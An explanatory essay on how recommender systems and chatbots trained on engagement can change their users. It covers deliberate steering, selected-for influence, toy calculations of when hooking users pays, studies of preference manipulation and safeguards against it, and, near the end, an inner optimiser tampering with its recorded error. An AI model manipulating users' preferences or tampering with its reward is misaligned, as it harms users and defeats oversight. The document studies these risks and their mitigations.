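# Whether an AI system needs an accurate model of its users to influence them: deliberate steering and selected-for influence

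## How systems trained on user responses can change their users

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a stock too large to browse. It might pick the posts in a social feed, the videos on a home page or the next song. A chatbot composes replies instead. Companies train both on how people respond, usually measured by clicks, viewing time, ratings and return visits, and training strengthens whatever drew the better response. But people's preferences, beliefs and habits also change in response to what a system shows or says. These changes are called *user dynamics*, and they affect the responses that the system is trained on next.

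Some changes in users raise the score a system is trained on. A person who checks a feed every hour produces more clicks than one who checks it weekly, so a system that creates the hourly habit will score better than one that leaves people as they were. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claimed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already do something of this kind. Accounts differ on what a system needs in order to change users this way. On one account, it needs a planner with a good predictive model of how people change. On the other, training and selection keep whatever behaviour changes users in ways that raise the score, even when nothing in the system represents the change.

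The term "user model" is ambiguous because it can mean anything in a system that predicts users. A system can predict very accurately whether a person will click on a video now, yet have no means of predicting how a month of such videos will affect that person. The *fidelity* of a user model is how closely it matches the real user dynamics. One can measure it by prediction error or, more leniently, by whether the model ranks the available actions correctly.

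### Training on responses

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how large feeds work, drawing on company posts, academic papers and leaked documents. A typical platform narrows its available items to about 500 candidates. Machine-learning models then estimate the probability that the user will like, comment on or share each candidate, and the platform sorts the candidates mainly by a weighted sum of those probabilities. The models learn by *gradient descent*, which compares a prediction with what the user did, slightly adjusts each of the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous record of past behaviour.

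A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose which item to show a user, based on what it has on record about them. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for a scroll past. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes recommendation in these terms. The state is the user together with the history of interactions, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is the user's feedback. A transition function describes how the recommendation affects the state, including how it changes the user.

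Chatbot training follows the same pattern with a different reward. As Russell (2023) explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, thousands of people rank possible answers from ChatGPT, the system learns from the rankings to score the quality of answers, and further training makes its answers score higher.

Rewards can also arrive late. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal goal for a Pinterest user as the expected value of

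R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back within a set period after moment t, and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9 per day, a reward a week away carries about 48% of the weight of a reward today. The expectation runs over the user dynamics, so a recommendation that changes the user changes the total.

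When γ is zero, only R₀ remains. A learner trained this way is *myopic*, meaning it maximises the immediate reward of each action regardless of how the action affects the user's later responses. For example, a feed is myopic if it scores a video by the chance of a click. Long-horizon training also counts later responses, as when a feed scores the video by visits over the following month.

A system can learn over a long horizon in two broad ways. A *model-based* learner estimates the probability that each action leads from one state to another (its *world model*) and uses these estimates to plan. A *model-free* learner adjusts its behaviour directly from reward, without making those estimates. For example, if people who saw serials came back more often, it shows more serials. Dean and Morgenstern note that reinforcement learning can in principle find high-reward policies without knowing the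 transition probabilities beforehand.

### Russell's claim and the objection to it

Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed presents, learns to change users' preferences rather than look for items they like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes him: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He reasons that a feed can serve predictable users items they will almost surely click, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account, the user's mind is the environment that the algorithm learns to modify as it maximises its reward. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

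The support for this claim about systems already in use is thinner than its tone suggests. In his Senate testimony, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) bases it on theoretical analysis and simulations, appeals to common sense for the link between extremity and predictability, and says that the platforms' secrecy rules out the large-scale experiments that could test it. The one paper cited for the claim, which Russell wrote with three co-authors, is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It argues that systems trained by long-horizon optimisation have direct incentives to manipulate users. The horizon matters to that conclusion, and an algorithm that maximises the chance of the next click does not have a long one. Russell also calls recommenders "very simple algorithms", which makes it harder to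 explain how one could come to favour slow changes in someone's politics that increase clicks only months later. Either the algorithm has more foresight than its simplicity suggests, or something other than foresight produces the effect.

This prompts the objection that deployed recommenders mostly predict the next click and have no model of how users change. Both parts of the objection have decent support. According to Thorburn and colleagues, ranking models are trained on past engagement and optimised for predictive accuracy. The code that X published in January 2026 fits this description. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a model that predicts engagement probabilities for each post and ranks posts by a weighted combination of them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) points out that most standard methods assume fixed preferences.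 Matrix factorisation, one of the most popular, fills in the missing ratings in a table of users and items as if ratings never changed. Some variants do model how ratings drift over time, though, and recommenders built on reinforcement learning treat preferences as a state that varies.

In the post, zdgroff also doubts that this effect is large, because making people more predictable is hard. Any gain from it should be hard to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already click on. A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation: extreme political content gets clicks, so the algorithm shows it, and people become more radical as a result.

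This objection seriously weakens the wording in *Human Compatible*, but it does not show that click predictors leave their users unchanged. Dean and Morgenstern study a mathematical model in which a person's tastes and each item are directions in space, and the person's affinity for an item, from −1 to 1, depends on the angle between them. Each showing turns the person's tastes towards an item they like, or away from one they dislike, in proportion to the affinity. If the recommender shows one item repeatedly, the person's tastes converge on it as long as the initial affinity is above zero. For example, if each showing has a strength of 0.1, an affinity of 0.2 rises to about 0.81 after twenty showings. The recommender therefore only has to get the sign of the initial affinity right. Dean and Morgenstern assume these dynamics rather than measure them, so real people may not behave this way.

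Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, though it had no effect on partisanship. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect because, according to the University of St.Gallen, people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Randomly assigning users can show that a feed changes opinions, but not why this feed favoured the content that changed them. The experiment also doesn't establish the self-reinforcing loop in reallyeli's story, from engagement to recommendations to beliefs and back to engagement. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo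 Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found some evidence for each link, mostly with small or context-dependent effects, but no study that covered the whole loop.

The first half of the objection is also becoming outdated. Wang and colleagues report that recommenders have moved from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention, although reinforcement learning remains hard to deploy because it needs a lot of interaction data and must choose among a vast number of items. To work around this, they studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two. About 4% of these users became that active. Saves and deep exploration of related images predicted the increase, while broad, shallow browsing did not. The engineers turned the predictive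 behaviours into rewards for the ranking models, and retention rose in live tests. The engineers had predicted the change in users' habits offline, so the ranking models themselves only had to learn which images lead to saves and further exploration.

### Deliberate, selected-for and incidental influence

*Deliberate steering* is influence that a system chooses because it predicts the user will change in a way that serves its objective. For example, a news app might predict that a week of crime stories would get an occasional reader to check the app every hour, and show crime stories for that reason, even though football stories would get more clicks today.

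*Selected-for influence* persists because training or selection rewarded its results, whether or not the system predicts them. Suppose a video feed is trained with a model-free method that rewards monthly visits, and it happens to show some people serials with cliffhangers. Those people get into the habit of coming back, their visits count as reward, and training makes cliffhangers more common. The feed doesn't need to predict anyone's habits for this to happen. This definition overlaps with that of deliberate steering, because training can also reward influence that a system plans. The disputed cases are those in which selection produces influence without a plan.

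*Incidental influence* is a change that the system causes but that isn't explained by a plan to produce it or a reward for producing it. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a listener who finds a new favourite album through a music recommender. If the recommender suggested the album only because the listener was likely to play it, the lasting change in taste is a by-product. By-products can also be harmful, and political radicalisation is one example if reallyeli's story is correct.

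Reallyeli also proposed asking whether training would still settle on a feed with as much extreme content if that content did not make people's views any more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away. If so, the change in users does not explain the feed, and the influence is incidental. If the extreme content would disappear, the change in users helps explain the feed, but the test does not show whether the system planned that change or training simply selected for behavior that produced it. Russell's claim also leaves both possibilities open. Another commenter, SamClarke, took it to mean only that changing preferences is a good strategy for scoring well in training, a reading on which the algorithm's intentions are irrelevant.

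All of this assumes that the user changed, which can be hard to establish. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) observes that when a system keeps learning, it is difficult to know whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. For example, in a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the recommender learning about a taste some users already had, because it had been showing them too few celebrity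 videos before the campaign produced the data. The same increase could also look like a bad habit that the feed had trained into people.

### A toy user

In an invented example, we can specify how the user changes. The user is either neutral or hooked. Each day, a system shows the user one item, either calm or sensational, and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks.

| User today | Item shown | Chance of a click | User tomorrow |
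|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Calm | 0.5 | Neutral |
| Neutral | Sensational | 0.4 | Hooked with chance 0.2, otherwise neutral |
| Hooked | Calm | 0.3 | Neutral with chance 0.2, otherwise hooked |
| Hooked | Sensational | 0.9 | Hooked |

An ordinary ranking model learns the click chances. The last column shows the user dynamics, and a system can predict the click chances perfectly without having any estimate of those dynamics.

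With a neutral user, a myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the calm item. It does not use the last column, so it would make the same choice whether a sensational item hooked neutral users every time or never. It also does not account for the 0.9 it could get from a hooked user day after day.

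## Deliberate steering: planning with a model of the user

A system that plans can use the column of the toy user's table that a myopic system ignores. Before choosing today's item, it predicts how each item would change the user and adds up the clicks that would follow. Whether it hooks the user depends on what its user model represents and how accurate that model is.

### What a user model represents

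A *click predictor* covers only the click chances in the toy user's table and none of the user dynamics.

An *explicit model of user dynamics* estimates how each item changes the user. Engineers sometimes specify these dynamics by hand. For example, Lankireddy and colleagues mention recommenders whose designers assume that an item becomes more rewarding the longer the user has gone without it. Other systems learn the dynamics from logs. To steer a user, a planner needs a model that predicts different changes for different items. If a music service forecasts that a listener will want more jazz by spring no matter what it plays, the planner can't use that forecast to choose between songs.

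A *value function* estimates the total reward that will follow an action, but not how that reward comes about. Suppose the toy user is neutral with 30 days left, and the system will show sensational items from tomorrow on. Showing a sensational item today is then worth about 24.5 clicks in total, and showing a calm one about 24.1. The value function contains only these totals. They depend on the chance of hooking the user, but nobody could work out that chance from the totals alone. A system that acts on a value function therefore fits the definition of deliberate steering only loosely, because it predicts a payoff rather than a change in the user.

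*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a recommender that combines a learned value function with a separate neural network that simulates the user. The simulator predicts how the user responds to an item, how long they spend on it, when they will return and whether they will leave the platform. The system includes a simulator because bad policies are costly to try out on real customers, and because learning a value function from old logs alone can become unstable. In a system like this, the predictions about users may be used only during training and not by the finished policy.

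### The planner's calculation

We can compare two fixed policies over 30 days for the same toy user, who is neutral on the first day. Always showing the calm item produces 0.5 clicks a day, or 15 in total.

If the system always shows the sensational item, the user is still neutral on day t with probability 0.8^(t−1), because each earlier day had a 20% chance of hooking them. A neutral user clicks with probability 0.4 and a hooked one with probability 0.9, so the expected clicks on day t are

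0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1)

This is 0.4 on the first day, 0.5 on the second and about 0.83 by the tenth. The total over 30 days is about 24.5.

A planner doesn't know that the true chance is 20%. It has an estimate, p, and predicts that the sensational policy will earn

27 − 0.5 × (1 − (1−p)^30) / p

clicks. This exceeds 15 as soon as p is above roughly 1.6%. The table gives the outcome for several estimates, assuming that the planner has the click chances right.

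| Estimated daily chance of hooking | Predicted clicks, always sensational | Policy the planner chooses | Clicks it actually earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | Calm | 15 |
| 1% | 14.0 | Calm | 15 |
| 2% | 15.6 | Sensational | 24.5 |
| 20% (true) | 24.5 | Sensational | 24.5 |
| 90% | 26.4 | Sensational | 24.5 |

So the planner can underestimate its own influence more than tenfold and still exploit the user. If it can change course from day to day, an even lower estimate is enough. On the first day, showing a sensational item loses 0.1 clicks, but a hooked user gives 0.4 extra clicks on each of the 29 days left, or 11.6 in all. Showing the item therefore raises expected clicks if the estimated chance of hooking the user exceeds 0.1/11.6, or about 0.9%. With an estimate of 2%, this planner would show sensational items for 17 days and then stop showing them to anyone still neutral. Only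 about 2% of users would still be neutral by then, so stopping loses less than a tenth of a click, averaged over all users.

Getting an estimate above the threshold wouldn't take much data either. Suppose someone shows the sensational item to twenty neutral users and can tell the next day who is hooked. There is about a 99% chance that at least one of them is, and even one in twenty would give an estimate of 5%, three times the threshold.

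If the planner's estimate is exactly zero, it never exploits the user. It expects 0.4 clicks a day from sensational items and 0.5 from calm ones, however far ahead it plans. It may still have incidental influence. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that treats preferences as fixed even though its recommendations shift them. In their model, it can polarise users if it mostly repeats what has worked and rarely tries anything else.

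The toy user is easy to influence because the effect is large, appears within a day, and can be observed by the system. A crude model is good enough when steering gains so many clicks that even a bad estimate falls on the right side of the threshold. Accuracy matters more near the threshold. If the true chance of hooking the user were 1%, a planner that estimated 2% would choose the sensational policy and get 14 clicks instead of 15.

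### Prediction error and correct ranking

The table also shows why fidelity needs two definitions: low prediction error and correct ranking of the available policies. The estimates of 1% and 2% have nearly the same prediction error, 19 and 18 percentage points, yet they lead to opposite choices. The estimate of 90% is off by 70 points but leads to the same choice as the true value. A steering system therefore has to rank the policies it is choosing between correctly, which it can do even with large prediction errors.

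People who study treatment decisions draw the same distinction. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that choosing the best treatment for each individual requires ranking the alternatives correctly but doesn't require accurate estimates of their effects.

A model can also predict accurately but rank actions badly. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used a standard simulated task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They started with a learned model of the cart that gave the controller a reward of 176. Then they altered the model's last layer to lower that reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy on held-out data. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, but they also found no clear trend between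 accuracy and reward across thousands of ordinary models when they measured accuracy over the whole range of situations. In a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

This makes accuracy a poor guide to whether a recommender could steer people. A myopic feed shows neutral toy users only calm items. A model that puts the chance of hooking them at zero and one that puts it at 90% both make no errors on that feed's records.

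### Planners that exploit their own errors

The planner so far has compared only two policies, but real planners search through enormous numbers of them, and this makes the model's errors do more harm to the planner's results. If none of a thousand kinds of video forms a habit in anybody, and the model's estimates of their effects are slightly noisy, the planner picks the kind with the highest estimate, which is the one the model overrates most. It then gives up clicks every day trying to build a habit that never forms.

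Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in simulated navigation and robotics tasks. Their planners search for a sequence of actions that a learned world model predicts will reach a goal. The researchers executed the current plan after every round of the search. On one task, getting through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the plans' predicted results kept improving. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven eventually failed between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. The other six lost at most 8%. Scores computed from the model's own predictions barely distinguished the bad plans from the good ones, so a planner can't easily detect that its plan is bad.

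Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, every imperfect model is exploitable if policies can mix actions in any proportions. This holds even among policies that are close to optimal.

Many such reversals are too small to matter, so they also work out when large ones are impossible. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome of any action, and let ε be the size of reversal one is willing to tolerate. With a discount factor γ, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

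H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of one click, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A planner that looks 30 days ahead needs a δ of about 0.12 percentage points or less, whereas the planner in the toy example chose correctly with an error of 18 points. The formula is much stricter because it covers the worst case over all environments and policies, while the toy example has one large, real opportunity. A myopic learner, which looks only one step ahead, satisfies the condition however bad its model is.

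Models of people have the same weakness. *Rethinking Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* lists three problems with training recommenders on simulated users: biases in the logs distort the estimated rewards, changes in users are hard to model, and there is little evidence that the simulators generalise.

 The list dates from 2022, and newer experiments with chatbots support the worry about generalisation.

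Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a chatbot by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user that each copy practised on. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a human. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots. The copy that practised on the role-player earned more and more reward in simulation, but in a study with 283 participants it won only 51% of comparisons with the original chatbot, no better than chance. The copy that practised on the model trained on human messages won 58%. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help. The chatbots were rewarded for helpful answers, not for changing users, so the experiment tests whether planning against a simulated person carries over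 to real people, but not whether it permits steering.

Models that play the role of users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered information, tolerated mistakes and showed no real annoyance. Simulation errors add up over a conversation. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the gap between simulated and real reward. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount at every turn, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so it is 31 times as large for thirty turns as for five.

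This is a serious objection to the idea that any crude model will do, and it is strongest for plans that run for months. But it is weaker when a system can observe its failures and correct them. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when the gripper missed it, and the planner exploited the mistake. Retraining one of the models on the planner's real failures, and then retraining the planner, raised success on the harder problems from 66.6% to 84.8%. A platform observes how its users respond every day, so it has plenty of data for such corrections, at least where the effects show up quickly.

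Frequent replanning may help too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation in one simulated task and suggests that this is because it predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Some models of real users are already good enough for practical decisions. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulations of YouTube Music users reliably predicted how new ways of asking new users about their tastes would perform when launched. However, learning what people like is easier than predicting how a feed will change them.

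### A recommender that learns how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues built the kind of model that deliberate steering requires and used it to train recommenders. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so they tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they could look up.

In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and so is the content of an item. Engagement is higher the closer the two directions are. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The chance of picking item x is proportional to

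(share of x in the mix) × exp(β × engagement with x)

where β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. The user's preferences then tend to move towards ones that would make the expected feed more enjoyable, a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

Users start near 130° on the circle. Those near 270° choose more consistently than those elsewhere, which makes them more profitable to a recommender. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's premise that some preferences make people more predictable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

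The learned model has no access to preferences, only to what the recommender offered and what the user picked. Its training data came from 7,500 interaction histories of ten steps each. Training works as follows:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences.
2. The formula for choices, which Carroll and colleagues assume they know, converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick.
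3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual picks.

To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they let it offer a mix of items, sample the user's pick from the model, add both to the history and repeat. The assumed choice formula links the picks to preferences, and they doubt that anyone could infer preferences from behaviour without some such assumption. The estimates were still good when they made the formula somewhat wrong, but got worse when they made it more wrong.

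They trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, then scored each user's picks by the user's current preferences (ordinary engagement), by the preferences the user started with, and by the "natural" preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. Low scores on the last two mean that the recommender has moved users' preferences far from where they would otherwise be. The table gives the true scores for the simulated users. Rounding affects some of the sums.

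| Recommender | Trained on | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Simulated users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | Simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon | Learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | Simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | Learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

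The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences into one narrow region of the circle, away from where they would naturally have gone. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues report that the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, and that the myopic one did 40% worse than a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. Both percentages compare the sums in the last column. The 40% gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. It also got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, a loss that would matter to a company.

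The third row is the most relevant to how accurate a model has to be. This recommender was trained only on the learned model, then tested on the simulated users. It earned less engagement than the recommender trained directly on those users, so the model's errors did reduce its performance. But it still earned more engagement than the myopic recommender, and it moved people further from their starting and natural preferences than any other recommender in the table. A planner with a flawed model can therefore do worse on its own objective while doing more damage to users.

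The model's own estimates were only partly accurate. It predicted engagement of 6.49 for the recommender trained inside it, which was close to the true value, but only 5.58 for the one trained on the simulated users, whose true engagement was 7.49. It therefore ranked these two in the wrong order. It correctly ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones on the sum, where the true differences were large.

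### The safeguard needs the same model

The penalty compares a user's choices with the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues predict those preferences with their learned model of user dynamics. They also use the model to simulate the users on which the recommender trains. The training objective adds the scores for starting and natural preferences to engagement. If a company set the weights on those two scores to zero, it would have the objective that produced the manipulative recommender and a user model good enough for pursuing it.

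Errors in the model also weaken the safeguard. The unpenalised recommender trained inside the model had an estimated score of 1.48 by natural preferences, but its true score was −1.83. An auditor who relied on the model would have badly underestimated how far this recommender moved people, but would still have preferred the penalised version.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) applies a similar approach to harmful content. In its experiments, a policy that accounts for how recommendations change people got more clicks and reduced harm more than the alternatives did for the overwhelming majority of users. This policy also steers users, though for a purpose most people would approve of, and it performed worse when users' profiles were harder to influence.

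### Planning without counting influence on the user

Another approach is to let a system plan but give it no credit for changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to what they call *delicate* state, meaning any part of the world that deliberate action can easily harm and for which a good reward is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are one example. Nobody wants to write down which beliefs a feed should encourage, so the paper proposes removing the incentive to influence beliefs at all.

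An ordinary planner scores an action by all the reward that follows from it. Under a *path-specific objective*, the planner scores the action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else may still respond to the action. The name refers to paths in a diagram of causes and effects. The score includes all paths from the action to the reward except those that run through the delicate state.

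For the toy user, the delicate state is whether the user is hooked, and the default is the calm item. The planner must therefore evaluate 30 days of sensational items as if a neutral user would stay neutral throughout. This lowers the sensational policy's score from 24.5 to 12, so the planner chooses the calm policy, which scores 15. The effect is the same as setting the estimated chance of hooking the user to zero, even if the system also has an accurate estimate of that chance.

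The designer can specify the default by freezing the user's preferences at their current values, using a simple rule for how preferences drift, or simulating what would happen under a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled option, but it again requires a model of user dynamics. Freezing preferences requires no such model, but it works only if they would not have changed much anyway.

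They tested all three on simulated readers who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Each version reduced preference drift without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, and added less than 15% to the training time. But some drift remained, and even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some. Removing the incentive keeps people safe only if influence that nobody is aiming for is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

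Another gap in the objective is that it removes the reward for hooking people but doesn't reward helping them recover. Suppose the toy user is already hooked when the system arrives. The planner takes that as given, compares 0.9 with 0.3 and shows the sensational item. It does the same every day, so the user never recovers, although calm items would free them in five days on average.

Designers also face practical difficulties. They have to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, find a way to measure them, and draw a correct causal diagram. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the objective depends on, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

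Farquhar and colleagues also raise the possibility that the articles a person finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalise them. A system with a path-specific objective gets no credit for the radicalisation, but it would still recommend the articles because the person wants to read them now.

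## Selected-for influence: reward without a plan

A system can come to hook the toy user without estimating the chance of hooking anyone. First, its behaviour has to vary enough that some neutral users see a sensational item, perhaps because the system tries items at random. One in five of those users is hooked the next day. Hooked users click more, which raises the measured reward. Training or selection then has to keep the behaviour that preceded the extra clicks. Otherwise, a few people are hooked but nothing makes the behaviour more common. Most of the disagreement about selected-for influence concerns this last step, especially which behaviour is credited with clicks that arrive weeks later.

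Some parasites change their hosts in a similar way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Breaking the Spell*, quoted in Pollack's *Cat People* (2012), opens with an ant that keeps climbing a blade of grass and falling off. A lancet fluke in its brain makes it climb, and the fluke must reach the stomach of a sheep or cow to complete its life cycle. Grazing animals are more likely to eat an ant at the top of a blade, as the University of Copenhagen's *Brain-altering parasite turns ants into zombies at dawn and dusk* explains. The fluke doesn't need to know anything about sheep, because the behavior spread through flukes whose ants climbed leaving more offspring. The analogy fails in that a company chooses the reward, decides how long to measure it, and can change both, whereas nobody chose what counts as success for a fluke. Biologists also disagree about how far such changes in hosts are adaptations,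 according to BioMed Central's *A tapeworm's extended phenotype reaches further than its host* (2015).

### Crediting later clicks to earlier choices

Suppose a model-free learner has so far shown calm items to neutral toy users and sensational items to hooked ones. On the first of 30 days, it shows some neutral users a sensational item as an experiment, then returns to its usual policy. A fifth of them become hooked and click 0.9 times a day from then on, while the rest click 0.5 times a day. Over the 30 days, these users average 17.2 clicks, against 15 for users who got a calm item on the first day. A learner that credits the whole month's clicks to the first choice will therefore show the sensational item more often, because it compares these two averages without estimating how many users the item hooked.

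Without such an estimate, the learner needs more time and data. Totals vary a lot from user to user, so the learner needs about 30 users in each group before the gap reaches twice its standard error, and must wait a month for the result. A planner that can identify which users are hooked learns enough from 20 users in one day.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, passes credit back in smaller steps. It keeps a value function, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. Over many repetitions, late rewards raise the estimates of the early choices that led to them.

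Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated news readers. Each reader received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. When the recommender showed partisan readers articles from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender tracked only what it had shown from each source and what the reader had clicked, and had no variable for the reader's opinions.

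With left-wing readers, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the reader's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the same with right-wing readers, with the political sides reversed. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, the kind of articles they already liked.

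By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a policy exploits users if the same learning process would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected later preferences. This is a more exact version of the test that reallyeli proposed for extreme content. The recommender's behavior in the second quarter of the session meets the definition, because it would gain nothing from showing readers a long run of articles they rarely click if it could not change their preferences.

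The simulation assumes that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on field studies, but they say their version is greatly simplified. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, a guarantee that the deep-learning versions used in industry lack. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept settling on the polarising policy even though a much less polarising one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that the system gained little extra reward by polarising readers, and a small gain is easy to lose in the noise of a real platform.

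### Why training on single answers may not reward influence

Most ranking models don't learn this way. They learn by *supervised learning*, in which training compares each prediction with what actually happened. *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, argues that this kind of training doesn't favour manipulation even when manipulation would improve the overall score. The argument has five steps:

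1. Training scores each answer separately and adjusts the parts of the network that produced it.
2. Suppose the network could answer one question in a way that makes the next question easier, at a small cost in accuracy on the first.
3. Training on the first question weakens the parts responsible, because they made that answer worse.
4. Training on the second question strengthens whichever parts gave the easy answer, regardless of which parts made the question easy.
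5. Other parts may be just as good at giving the easy answer. They share the gain without having paid the cost, so the manipulative part can lose more than it gets back.

For example, suppose the manipulation lowers accuracy by 1 unit on the first question and raises it by 3 on the second. If the responsible part received the whole gain, it would grow. If it has to share the gain equally with four other parts, it receives 0.6, which is less than the 1 it lost, so it shrinks and the network misses a net gain of 2. Demski compares the parts that share the gain to parasites.

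This bears on Russell's claim that click-trained algorithms make people more predictable. If Demski is right, gradient descent does not consistently push a click predictor towards making future clicks easier to predict, even though that would improve its accuracy. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly tracks how actions affect rewards over time.

Demski presents the argument as rough intuition and allows exceptions. The parts that make the next question easy may happen to be the same ones that exploit it, though this arrangement is fragile if other parts can also exploit the easy question. A more serious exception is an *inner optimiser*, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Its strategies may be too complicated for other parts of the network to exploit, so it would keep the whole gain. But Demski adds that its goal might not involve later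 questions at all.

Commenting on this exception, Wei Dai suggested that training could produce an inner optimiser whose goal is a low recorded error. Once capable enough, it might tamper with the computer that stores the error instead of giving better answers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought this unlikely because he expected inner optimisers to have simpler goals that don't require a detailed model of the computer they run on. Dai replied that simpler goals would lead to worse scores on sufficiently varied data, so enough training might still replace them.

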